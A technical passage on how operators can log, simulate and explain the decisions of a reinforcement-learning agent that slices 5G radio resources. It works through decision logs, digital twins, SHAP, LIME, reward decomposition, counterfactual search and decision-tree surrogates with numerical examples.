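An agent that draws its actions at random will sometimes take an unlikely one, even after training. Polese and colleagues found that their agent's actions were spread evenly early in training and concentrated on several actions by the end. At two decisions a second, an action with a probability of 2% would be drawn about 3,500 times a day. If the cut was one of these, it was mostly due to chance, and a list of influential measurements would mislead the engineer. The operator therefore needs a record of both the probabilities and the action drawn. Always taking the most likely action would avoid the problem, but the agent might then behave differently than it did when it passed its tests.

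Each action also sets the blocks and the scheduling rules together. In one example from Fiandrino and colleagues, the agent kept the split at 36, 3 and 11 blocks but changed the rule for every slice, and the broadband bitrate rose. An engineer can't tell from that step alone whether the new broadband rule was responsible. Steps that change several settings at once are common, since about half of all transitions changed both the blocks and the rules. If the log stores each setting separately, an engineer can search for steps where only one changed.

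An agent's behaviour also depends on which actions it is allowed to take. Polese and colleagues trained one agent without the action that their standard agent used most often, which gave 36 blocks to broadband, 3 to machine-type traffic and 11 to low-latency traffic. The restricted agent most often chose 36, 9 and 5, and it failed to keep the low-latency buffer small. If an engineer asked why it didn't leave 11 blocks for low-latency traffic, the true answer would be that its designers had removed that option, which no analysis of the measurements would reveal.

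Fiandrino and colleagues also point out that an agent's past actions influence its later ones. A cut to six blocks fills the buffer, the fuller buffer appears in the next input, and the agent responds to it, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. An unbroken sequence of records lets the engineer trace the full buffer back to the step where it began to fill.

### Retrained agents and shared cells

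An explanation can go out of date. Polese and colleagues first trained an agent on traffic in which broadband users received far more data than the others, then continued its training with equal traffic for all users. The agent gradually shifted to a new set of actions, with more balanced splits. Moving it from the emulator to an indoor testbed with three smartphones affected it much less. At least for this agent, a change in traffic is a stronger reason to distrust an old explanation than a change in radio conditions.

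The operator therefore has to label every decision with the version of the agent and its encoder, and keep a copy of each version. Judging by the layer sizes, the encoder and the two networks have roughly 50,000 weights, or about 200 kilobytes, excluding the output layers. Old copies also let the operator return to an earlier version, which Lu and colleagues list among the things that agents trained in simulation need in live networks.

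Other programs may be changing the same cell at the same time. Boggess and colleagues note that the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each program has 100 possible actions, two programs have 10,000 combinations of actions and three have a million. Nobody can study every combination in advance, but an operator can record which one occurred if all the programs use the same clock.

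Another program can also replace the agent's action before it takes effect. EXPLORA can do this when it runs as an xApp between the agent and the base station. An engineer who sees only the final settings might then spend hours trying to explain a choice the agent didn't make.

### The decision log

Together, these records make up a decision log, with one entry for each step.

| Field | What to store | What an engineer can do with it |
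|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | All 90 readings before scaling and compression, with their times and a mark for missing ones | Link the action to KPIs, and rerun the agent on changed readings |
| Action probabilities | The likeliest actions and the probability of each | Tell a firm choice from a near tie or a rare draw |
| Action sampled | The blocks and scheduling rule for each slice, as separate settings, with the probability of that action | Find steps where only one setting changed |
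| Value estimates | The critic's estimate, and a KPI forecast if the agent makes one | Find steps that went worse than expected |
| Reward components | The term for each slice, with its weight | See which slice lost when another gained |
| Model version | Labels for the agent, the encoder and the menu of permitted actions | Load exactly what was running |
| Overrides and other commands | The action carried out, who or what replaced the agent's choice and why, and what other programs did | Look for the cause in the right program |

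Fiandrino and colleagues' design can save the state, the action and the explanation in the controller's data store for later debugging. To answer the questions in the previous section, an operator would also need to save at least the probabilities and the value estimates.

A slicing agent's log is small. Each decision has 90 measurements of 4 bytes each, or 360 bytes. An agent that decides every 500 milliseconds makes 172,800 decisions a day, which produces about 62 megabytes of raw measurements per cell. In Fiandrino and colleagues' example, new measurements arrive 250 milliseconds after an action, and an agent that acted at that pace would produce about 124 megabytes. The 20 most likely actions and the remaining fields should fit in another 150 bytes per decision. With a decision every 500 milliseconds, the total is about 88 megabytes per cell per day, or 2.6 terabytes a month for 1,000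 cells. ETSI's concern that detailed records could overload a fast system therefore hardly applies to a slicing agent, though it does apply to link adaptation, which has only microseconds for each decision.

### Simulators and twins in place of rewinding

With the log and a copy of the agent's program, an engineer can test the agent on a fuller buffer and get an exact result. The engineer can only estimate whether the robots would have kept working with 12 blocks, because that depends on how the network would have behaved, and there is no copy of the network to test.

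The simplest way to test a different action is to replay the recorded conditions with it, but the original action may have shaped those conditions. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with more than ten months of data from Puffer, a video streaming experiment that assigns viewers to bitrate algorithms at random. A standard simulator replays recorded download speeds as if they would have been the same under any algorithm. But a player that requests smaller pieces of video may get lower speeds, because a connection takes time to reach the available capacity.

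This simulator's predictions of playback stalling were off by 49–68%. CausalSim, which first estimates the underlying state of the connection, had errors of 28% or less. In one case, the standard simulator predicted that a retuned algorithm would stall 1.34 times as much as a rival. When Alomar and colleagues tested the algorithm on real viewers, it stalled only 0.7 times as much.

Replay would be at least as risky for the slicing agent, whose three KPIs all depend on how many blocks each slice had. A fairer replay would start from the data arriving for each slice and the signal quality of each phone, so the operator should add both to the log. Even the arriving data depend partly on the agent, because many applications send less when the network slows down and a stopped robot may send nothing.

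Engineers can also look for similar moments when the agent acted differently, but this comparison can mislead them if the log is incomplete. In an example from *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks* (Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin, 2026), a controller chooses between two scheduling rules based partly on how much radio capacity is free, and the log omits that capacity. If the controller uses one rule mainly when there is plenty of free capacity, that rule will look better than it is.

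Qchohi and colleagues' method gives a range that should contain the unseen KPI with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Ranges based only on ordinary records can miss the true value too often. Records of randomly chosen actions give reliable ranges, but operators have few such records, so the ranges are wide. The method combines both kinds of record. In experiments on scheduling and handovers, its ranges stayed reliable and were narrower than those based on random actions alone. This reliability holds on average over many situations, so it isn't guaranteed for a particular incident.

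The decision log removes much of this problem for the slicing agent, because it contains everything the agent received and the only other influence on the agent's choice is the random draw. Overrides remain a problem, because the person who stepped in may have known something that the log doesn't contain. The random draw makes a single action harder to explain but helps in judging the alternatives, as long as the agent takes them reasonably often. Deliberately adding more randomness can make service worse, though. When Polese and colleagues let their agent explore random actions, users' throughput fell until the agent had settled on a new policy.

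The most ambitious substitute is a network twin, a virtual copy of the network updated with live measurements. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that a twin can forecast an action's likely effects, but that the forecast alone doesn't settle whether the action should be allowed.

A twin's forecast also depends on how accurately it models the network. According to *MORPH* (2026), custom simulators often leave out retransmissions, the overhead of control signals and processing delays. All three add to the time a packet takes, so a simulator without them is least trustworthy for the low-latency slice. *Tiny-Twin* (Mamaghani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) runs the full 5G software on ordinary processors and can replay the same radio conditions repeatedly. It supports up to ten phones at once, which is enough for one six-phone cell in the slicing agent's test scenario but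 not for a busy commercial cell. Colosseum is much larger but still only approximates a real network. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) lists hardware flaws, changing radio propagation and unexpected interference among the things that such platforms simplify.

A twin's error is hard to measure because the alternative it predicts never happened. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses an emulator as the "real" network. Running the emulator again with a different instruction but the same random seed shows what would have happened, and researchers can compare that with a simplified twin's forecast. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) uses one model for both the live network and the twin, then gives the twin a wrong value for the transmit power of neighbouring cells, so the researchers know exactly how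 wrong the twin is. But an operator's twin will have many errors at once, most of them unknown.

Some studies use one model to check another. *RAN-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that uses the same recorded history to forecast what happens if an operator puts a cell to sleep to save energy and what happens if the cell stays awake. The researchers compare both forecasts with a calibrated digital twin, which is a sensible test of whether the model responds properly to a change of action. But the twin is the only reference for the action the operator didn't take, so a mistake in the twin would go unnoticed.

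An engineer can still do a partial check by first running the twin with the action the agent took. Suppose the twin predicts 80 kilobytes in the low-latency buffer with six blocks, and the base station measured 100. If the twin then predicts 75 kilobytes with 12 blocks, the 5-kilobyte difference is too small, given the 20-kilobyte error, to show that the cut caused the buildup. A prediction of 5 kilobytes would be much stronger evidence that it did. The twin could still be accurate at six blocks and wrong at 12, so the engineer should also test it on logged steps when the slice had 12 blocks and similar traffic.

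## Explaining a single decision

A twin can help show whether the cut filled the buffer, but not why the agent made it. To find out why, the engineer loads the logged readings into copies of the encoder and the agent, changes the readings and looks at what the agent does. Some explanation methods need nothing more, but others rely on estimates the agent has to learn in training, so an operator who wants to use those methods must ask for the estimates before anything goes wrong.

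### Gradients: how a small change in a reading affects the choice

Attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the cut when the 90 readings are $x$, with the encoder and the agent combined into one model. The simplest score for reading $i$ is the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + h, \dots, x_{90}) - f(x)}{h}$$

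A reading's gradient score measures how quickly an action's probability changes when that reading changes slightly and the others stay the same. One forward and one backward pass through the neural network give the scores for all 90 readings.

The gradient can be close to zero for an input that strongly affects the decision. Suppose the probability of the cut is 0.46 whenever the low-latency buffer holds less than 5 kilobytes, then falls to 0.10 as the buffer grows to 20 kilobytes. When the buffer is empty, a small change in its size doesn't change the probability, so the gradient is zero, even though the cut would have been much less likely with 20 kilobytes in the buffer.

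Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual one:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If the baseline has 20 kilobytes in the buffer, the line crosses the steep part of the curve and the buffer gets a high score. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the engineer can easily check the calculation. They also depend on the baseline, and the step just before the cut is a sensible choice if the engineer wants to know what changed.

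The engineer can also score the readings against a particular foil by replacing $f$ with the logarithm of a ratio, such as the probability of the cut divided by the probability of leaving the slice at 12 blocks. A reading that raises both probabilities by the same factor then scores zero. In the incident, the growing broadband buffer should score highly when the foil is leaving the slice alone, and close to zero when the foil is taking the blocks from machine-type traffic.

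These calculations are fast enough for the near-real-time controller. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) used a neural network to predict a phone's download speed on a 5G testbed. The prediction took 5.2 milliseconds, and integrated gradients with five points along the line, combined with weights from inside the network, added 2.8 milliseconds. They estimated offline that SHAP would add about 15 milliseconds with only 16 samples. Their network didn't choose actions, so these figures are only a rough guide for a slicing agent.

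Software often displays gradient scores as a saliency map, which is a heat map over the input. Some of these maps fail basic tests of whether they reflect the neural network at all.

### LIME: a simple model that holds near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs and not its weights. LIME fits a simple model $g$ that imitates the complicated one near a single input:

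$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, w_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. Guo's 2019 review prints this formula as a maximisation, which would select the least faithful and most complicated model, but the text below it correctly describes a minimisation.

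For weighted sums, the error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} w_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad w_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ lists which parts of the original it keeps, and $D$ is the distance between $x$ and $z$. The width $\sigma$ sets how close an altered copy must be to count for much. For the slicing agent, the calculation would go as follows:

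1. Group the 90 readings into nine parts, one for each KPI of each slice.
2. Keep a random selection of the parts and replace the others with typical values.
3. Run the encoder and the agent on the altered readings and note the probability of the cut.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original.
5. Pick the few parts that matter most, perhaps three, and fit a weight to each.

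The parts that the explanation scores can be anything a person understands, even if the model takes different inputs. This is useful for an agent that receives nine compressed numbers, because the engineer still gets scores for buffers and bitrates.

In 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one from a large image network took about 10 minutes. The slicing agent and its encoder together have only about 50,000 weights, so running them on 5,000 samples takes about 250 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

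Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to examine a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word belonged to the atheism group. A slicing agent trained on one emulator could learn a similar shortcut and still pass every test on that emulator.

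Keeping or replacing all ten buffer readings together can't reveal whether the agent responds to their order, for example because they show the buffer shrinking. The agent's behaviour near $x$ may also be too irregular for any weighted sum to imitate. The engineer can detect this by measuring how far $g$ is from $f$ on the same samples, and that error should be shown next to the scores.

### SHAP: dividing the credit between readings

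Readings often matter in combination. Suppose the engineer runs the agent with the two suspicious signals from the incident, replacing each in turn with typical values. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Signals left as they were in the incident | Probability of the cut |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Empty low-latency buffer only | 0.15 |
| Growing broadband buffer only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.46 |

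Together the two signals raise the probability by 0.41, and the question is how to split that between them. If the engineer adds the empty buffer first, it contributes 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. If the engineer adds it second, it contributes 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_{\text{empty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.36) = 0.23, \qquad \phi_{\text{growing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0.31) = 0.18$$

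The two values add up to 0.41. For a set $F$ of $n$ inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the average output when the model knows only the inputs in $S$. SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or approximating these values.

An engineer could easily misread the 0.23 as a prediction of what happens when one reading changes. If the low-latency buffer had held a typical amount, the probability of the cut would have fallen by 0.36, from 0.46 to 0.10. The Shapley value is smaller because, to divide credit fairly, it splits the joint effect of the two signals equally between them.

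The exact calculation uses every subset of the inputs. Ninety readings have about $10^{27}$ subsets, too many to evaluate, but the nine KPI groups have only 512. With replacement values taken from 100 logged steps, the calculation requires 51,200 runs of the agent, which take a few seconds. Grouping the readings therefore makes the answer faster to compute and easier to understand.

If the software fills in each missing reading independently, it may combine a busy slice's bitrate with an idle slice's packet count, and the agent's response to such an input means little. To avoid this, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) outlines a way to draw the missing values from those that occur together with the known values.

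The engineer also has to decide which output to divide among the inputs. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an action, the return the agent actually earns and the return it predicts. A growing broadband buffer could raise the probability of the cut and lower the critic's predicted return, because waiting packets usually mean less reward to come. An engineer who applies SHAP to the critic would then see a negative score for the reading that prompted the cut.

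The return the agent actually earns is the hardest output to divide among the readings, because it takes many simulated runs to find out how well the agent would do without each one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) outlines a sampling method to reduce this work but doesn't test its accuracy or speed.

### Guo's drone base stations

In *Partially Explainable Big Data Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green 5G UAV*, Guo (2020) tried to build an agent that can explain itself, a year after calling for such agents. The agent controls drones that carry small base stations over London. At each step, a drone can stay and serve its current users, fly to an area with unmet demand, or go and recharge. Data on demand came from the records of more than 100 real base stations, and complaints about service came from 430,000 geotagged tweets.

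The reward at each step is

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,[\,l_m - l_u + e_m - e_u\,] + \lambda\,[\tanh(B\,l_m) - 1]$$

Here $l_m$ and $e_m$ are the traffic load and complaints the drone is handling, $l_u$ and $e_u$ are those left unmet elsewhere, and $B$ is the size of its battery. The last term penalises flying with almost no traffic to serve. The agent also observes how much battery each drone has now and how much it would have left after moving.

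In an example with ten drones, Guo explained two decisions by picking out the inputs with weights of 0.5 or more in the first stage of the neural network. Drone 3 moved to a new area, and its high-weight inputs were the battery it would have left, the unmet load and the unmet complaints. Drone 7 stayed where it was. It would have had very little battery left after moving, and that input had the highest weight, 0.9.

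These explanations are plausible and use terms an engineer understands. But a weight in the first stage only shows how strongly an input enters the network. Later layers, which estimate the values of states and actions, can amplify, cancel or reverse the input's effect, and Guo left explaining those layers for future work. The load drone 7 was already serving also had a weight of 0.5, which meets the threshold, and would be an obvious reason to stay, but Guo's explanation doesn't mention it.

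Guo also reports no test of either explanation. An easy test would be to raise the value for the battery that drone 7 would have left, run the network again and see whether the drone now moves. Without such a test, the explanations for each drone are plausible but may be wrong. Gradients or SHAP would also have been better than first-stage weights, because they take every layer into account.

### Reward decomposition: what each action gains and loses

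Attribution can show that an empty buffer prompted the cut, but not what the agent stood to gain from it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, address this by splitting the reward into its separate aims, indexed by $c$. The value of an action then splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

A separate critic learns each $Q_c$. The slicing agent's reward already has three terms, which for short can be called throughput, packets and delay. Suppose a version of the agent that learns $Q$ values compares two actions, with these invented scores:

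| Aim | A: cut to six blocks | B: keep 12 blocks | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| Packets | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Delay | −4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The agent chooses B because B is better by 3.5 on delay and worse by only 3 on throughput. Packets do not affect the choice. The two actions make very different trade-offs, which their similar totals, 4 and 4.5, do not show.

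The table also shows that a small change in one score could change the choice. If the delay critic had scored the cut at −3 instead of −4, A would have totalled 5 and been chosen. After a real incident, an engineer could compare the delay score with what happened to the buffer and see whether the agent had underestimated the harm or had predicted it correctly but calculated that the throughput gain outweighed it.

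The full list of differences becomes long when there are many aims. To shorten it, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In the example, the disadvantages of B add up to 3, and its lower delay alone outweighs them. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all those advantages necessary, which here is the loss of throughput. This barely shortens the list when there are three aims, but they mention a video game agent with more than ten aims.

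The critics must not learn in isolation. After each step, critic $c$ updates its estimate with its own reward $r_c$:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)\big], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. All the critics use the same next action $a^+$, the one with the highest total. An older method lets each critic assume that its own favourite action comes next. A throughput critic trained that way would assume that broadband gets the blocks from then on, and a delay critic would assume that the low-latency slice gets them. Both futures can't happen, so the sum is too optimistic.

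Juozapaitis and colleagues showed the problem in a small grid game, where an agent trained the older way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold critic assigned value to every move that kept the game going, because the agent could still fetch gold later, while taking the treasure would end the game. They proved that with the shared next action, the estimates for every aim converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in tables. In the same game, the version with function approximation came very close to the correct values.

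Splitting the reward into its components can reveal faults that are hidden in the total. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's actions depended almost entirely on extra rewards for low speed and for being near the landing pad. Designers add such rewards to make learning easier. The rewards for the task itself, landing safely and avoiding a crash, had little effect.

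The method has begun to appear in work on communications. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists it among the ways to explain reinforcement learning. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies it to several agents that adapt the encoding of extended-reality traffic.

### The limit for PPO agents

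In the worked example, the agent adds up each action's three scores and takes the action with the highest total. The table therefore shows the whole comparison, but not how the neural networks computed each score.

In EXPLORA's slicing agent, by contrast, the actor alone chooses the action, and the critic estimates only $V(s)$. Splitting the critic's estimate into three would show how good the situation looks for each slice but wouldn't compare two actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to add separate value estimates for each part of the reward to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms. To produce the table above for a PPO agent, a developer would need to estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each action.

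Even then, the table would show how the critics value the actions, not why the policy chose one. Training adjusts the actor in small steps over many situations, using the critics' estimates at the time, so the actor's preferences in a particular state can differ from the finished critics' scores. Suppose the critics score keeping the blocks at 4.5 and the cut at 4, while the actor gives the cut a probability of 0.46 and keeping the blocks 0.41. If the agent makes the cut, the scores wouldn't explain why, because they favor keeping the blocks.

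The critics' estimates may also be wrong for actions the agent rarely takes, because the critics were trained on few examples of what follows those actions. Engineers often ask about these same actions when they want to know why the agent did not choose something else.

Reward decomposition is still useful for a PPO agent if the operator treats it as secondary evidence. The log can record how often the actor's most likely action is also the one the critics score highest. If the two match at 98% of steps, the critics' scores for each reward component are at least a good guide to what the policy tends to favour, but at 60% the engineer shouldn't use those scores to explain the agent's choices.

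### When the agent expects the rewards to come

A score of −4 for delay could mean either a short, severe backlog now or a slight one that lasts for minutes. The factory's robots might keep working through one of these but stop during the other.

One way to find out is to simulate. van der Waa and colleagues construct the alternative agent for their comparisons by adding a bonus to the learned values:

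$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ holds the agent's own values, and $Q_I$ adds a bonus to the actions the asker has in mind. The bonus shrinks with distance from the starting state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. A model of the network predicts each next state with and without the bonus, and small classifiers turn these states into terms a person knows, such as "low-latency buffer over its limit". A PPO agent has no $Q_t$, so a developer would have to add the bonus to the actor's scores.

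Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that this method follows only the most likely course of events. If a surge in broadband traffic has a 40% chance, the most likely future may contain no surge, in which case the explanation leaves out the main risk. They also object that the method needs a fully known model of the environment. This is slightly overstated, since van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model, but small errors in a learned model build up with every simulated step.

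The agent can instead learn the forecast directly, as Towers's modified agents do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give each action a list with one entry for each of the next $N$ steps and one for everything after that. The entries add up to the action's value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^i r_{t+i}\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]$$

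In one example, a drone can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. The lists of discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for the chest and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for the coins. Both routes yield 4 points, but three of the coins come sooner than the chest, so the agent discounts them less.

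Comparing the lists for two actions can show that the choice between them hardly mattered. Towers and colleagues compared firing now with doing nothing in an Atari game. Firing brought a reward a little sooner than waiting did, but the expected rewards after that were the same. If the engineer asks why the slicing agent didn't wait one more step, the two lists might differ only for a second or so, which would mean that the exact timing of the cut was unimportant.

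The method requires a moderate amount of computation. Retraining an Atari agent took about seven hours on one graphics processor. It ran 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary training, and scores in the games were similar. The lists covered 40 steps, which is only 20 seconds for a slicing agent that acts every half second. Each entry can also cover several steps, so 40 entries of 15 steps each would cover five minutes, but the engineer couldn't see what happens within any 7.5-second block.

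They also provide a version for critics that estimate $V(s)$, which suits PPO. This version predicts what follows from a state under the usual policy, so it can't compare two actions. In the Atari games, a reward was typically 0 or 1, so the expected reward was the probability of getting a reward of 1. But a reward from a network can take any value, so an expected reward of 0.3 could mean a near-certain reward of 0.3, or a 50% chance of 0.6 and otherwise nothing.

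Ruggeri and colleagues, two of whom work at Ericsson, forecast events instead of rewards. For an event the engineer names, such as "the low-latency buffer exceeds 20 kilobytes", their method estimates

$$E_h(s,a) = P(\text{the event occurs } h \text{ steps later} \mid s, a, \text{ then the usual policy})$$

The agent learns the expected number of events, discounted over time, within one step, within two steps and so on. Subtracting each total from the next gives the probability of an event at each step. The agent can learn these totals from records of other behaviour, so it can also forecast the results of actions it didn't choose, provided the records include those actions.

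They tested the method on a simulated taxi that can get stuck in traffic and run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi picking up its passenger after four or five steps and usually finishing the trip without refuelling. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger more than a dozen steps later. Someone who saw the two forecasts would learn the plan and the fuel level at which it changes.

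The forecasts had mean squared errors below 0.001, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that they are accurate and reliable. But for actions the taxi didn't choose, the worst forecast of the probability that it would be moving at a given step was off by about 0.78, averaged over ten training runs. Someone investigating a single incident could be relying on a forecast that wrong. The test also used a small grid, and Ruggeri and colleagues leave radio networks to future work.

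### Searching for the change that would have altered the action

To find a counterfactual in which the agent would have taken $b$, the action the engineer expected, the software searches for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x' \in R}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } b \text{ is the most likely action in } x'$$

Here $d$ measures how far the changed readings $x'$ are from the real ones, and $R$ is the set of situations the network can reach. The distance should measure the change in each KPI relative to its normal variation. Otherwise a change of 1,000 bytes in a buffer would count far more than a change of 1 megabit per second in a bitrate, just because the number is larger.

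One way to search is to follow the gradient. The software changes the readings in small steps that make $b$ more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original values, until the action changes. This takes at most a few hundred passes through the agent's neural network. But the gradient doesn't account for which readings are possible in the communication network, so the result may be a combination that never occurs.

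For example, the search might raise the low-latency buffer from 0 to 30 kilobytes between two readings while leaving the bitrate and the packet count unchanged. A buffer grows by the data that arrive minus the data that leave, so this situation is impossible if the slice received only 5 kilobytes in that time.

An impossible counterfactual is misleading because the agent was not trained on such inputs, so its response to them reveals little about how it behaves in service. The engineer also can't use an answer like "The agent would have kept 12 blocks if the buffer had filled without any traffic arriving" to decide which alarm to set or which sensor to check.

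Each reading must be plausible, and the readings must fit together both at each moment and over time. The slicing agent's input covers ten measurements of each KPI, and some sequences can arise only after particular actions. For example, a long run of high bitrates in the low-latency slice may require 20 blocks in that slice. If the agent never assigns that many, the network can't produce such a run under that agent's control.

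The safest place to search is the decision log, because everything in it really happened. Within seconds, a computer can measure the distance from the incident to each of a day's 172,800 entries and return the nearest one in which the agent preferred to keep 12 blocks.

The nearest logged case usually differs from the incident in several ways. Suppose its low-latency buffer held 22 kilobytes, its low-latency bitrate was 10% higher and its broadband buffer was slightly smaller. The engineer can reset these values to those from the incident one at a time and rerun the agent after each change. If the agent still keeps the 12 blocks after the broadband buffer is reset, the difference in that buffer was irrelevant. The engineer should reset the buffer and bitrate of the same slice together, because changing only one could again produce an impossible state.

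If the log contains no similar situation, the engineer can start a simulator or digital twin from the network's state a minute before the incident, vary the arriving traffic and let the agent run. This produces only situations that the simulated network can reach. It is slower than searching the log, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

A very small counterfactual change can also show that a choice was nearly a tie. With probabilities of 0.46 for the cut and 0.41 for keeping the blocks, an extra half kilobyte in the buffer might be enough to reverse the order. To find out what would have made the agent clearly prefer 12 blocks, the engineer can require the probability of keeping them to reach, say, 0.8.

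### Choosing a method for each question

| Question | Method | What the operator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Gradients, LIME or SHAP | Copies of the agent and encoder, and the logged readings | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds for a slicing agent |
| Why not that action? | Gradients of a probability ratio | The same | The same |
| Why not that action, in terms of aims? | Reward decomposition | A critic for each aim that can score individual actions | Extra training |
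| What was the expected result? | Forecasts of rewards or events | Extra outputs in the agent, or a model of the network | Extra training, or simulation for each question |
| What would have changed the action? | Counterfactual search | The log, or a simulator if the log has no close match | A search through the log |

The engineer in the incident should probably begin with a counterfactual search and SHAP on the nine KPI groups, because both work on a running agent without retraining it. Each can also reveal a mistake in the other. If SHAP gives the low-latency buffer the highest score but no realistic change to the buffer alters the action, one of the results is wrong.

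Two of the eight questions can be answered without a method of this kind, because the log records what the agent observed and the reward formula defines what training optimised.

The log and the forecasts only partly cover the question of certainty. The log holds the action probabilities, but these don't show whether training included similar situations. An agent can give an action a probability of 0.99 in a situation unlike any it has met before. Most of the forecasts come without a range, which Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

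These methods also do not show whether the buffer was really empty. If the ten zeros came from a failed counter, SHAP would still identify the empty buffer as the main reason for the cut, which would correctly explain the agent's decision but misdescribe the network.

These methods do not show when the agent acts this way, because each explanation covers only one step. An engineer who worked through all 212 of the past week's cuts would have 212 sets of scores and would still have to find the rule behind them.

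## Summarising what an agent does across situations

To find one rule behind 212 cuts, an engineer needs a description of the agent's behaviour that is short enough to read. One option is a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate the agent. Another is a graph showing how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and what follows. Since 2020, researchers have built four such systems for network agents, each meant to fix a weakness in earlier ones. All four make behaviour readable by leaving out details that can matter in an incident.

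### Metis: a decision tree that imitates the agent

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Metis, which turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree. The paper's main example is Pensieve, an agent that chooses bitrates for streamed video. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Pensieve has 25 inputs, including the previous bitrate, recent download speeds and the amount of video in the player's buffer. For each segment of about four seconds, it picks one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A video player's buffer should be full, unlike a base station's, because playback stops when it runs out. Pensieve's reward measures quality of experience, which rises with the bitrate and falls with stalls and abrupt changes in quality.

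To build the tree, Metis first runs Pensieve and records each state with the bitrate Pensieve chose. It then fits a tree to these records. The tree makes occasional mistakes, and one mistake can drain the buffer and lead to situations that are missing from the records because Pensieve would have avoided them. So when the tree strays from Pensieve's path, Metis lets Pensieve take over, records Pensieve's choices and fits the tree again. Metis repeats this until the tree stays close to Pensieve's path.

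The second step gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. Metis draws each recorded state $s$ and action $a$ for the training data with probability

$$p(s,a) \propto V(s) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

Suppose $V$ is 40 in two states. In the first, the buffer is almost empty and the worst bitrate has a $Q$ of 10. In the second, the buffer is well filled and the worst bitrate has a $Q$ of 38. The differences are 30 and 2, so resampling draws the first state 15 times as often as the second. Resampling improved the quality of experience on 73% of the recorded network conditions, with a median gain of 1.5% over all of them.

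The third step prunes the tree by removing branches that improve its accuracy too little to justify the added size. Pensieve's tree could reach about 1,000 leaves, the end points that hold a tree's outputs. With 200 leaves, the tree's average quality of experience was within 0.6% of that of Pensieve itself. In the last step, the operator can run the tree in place of the neural network.

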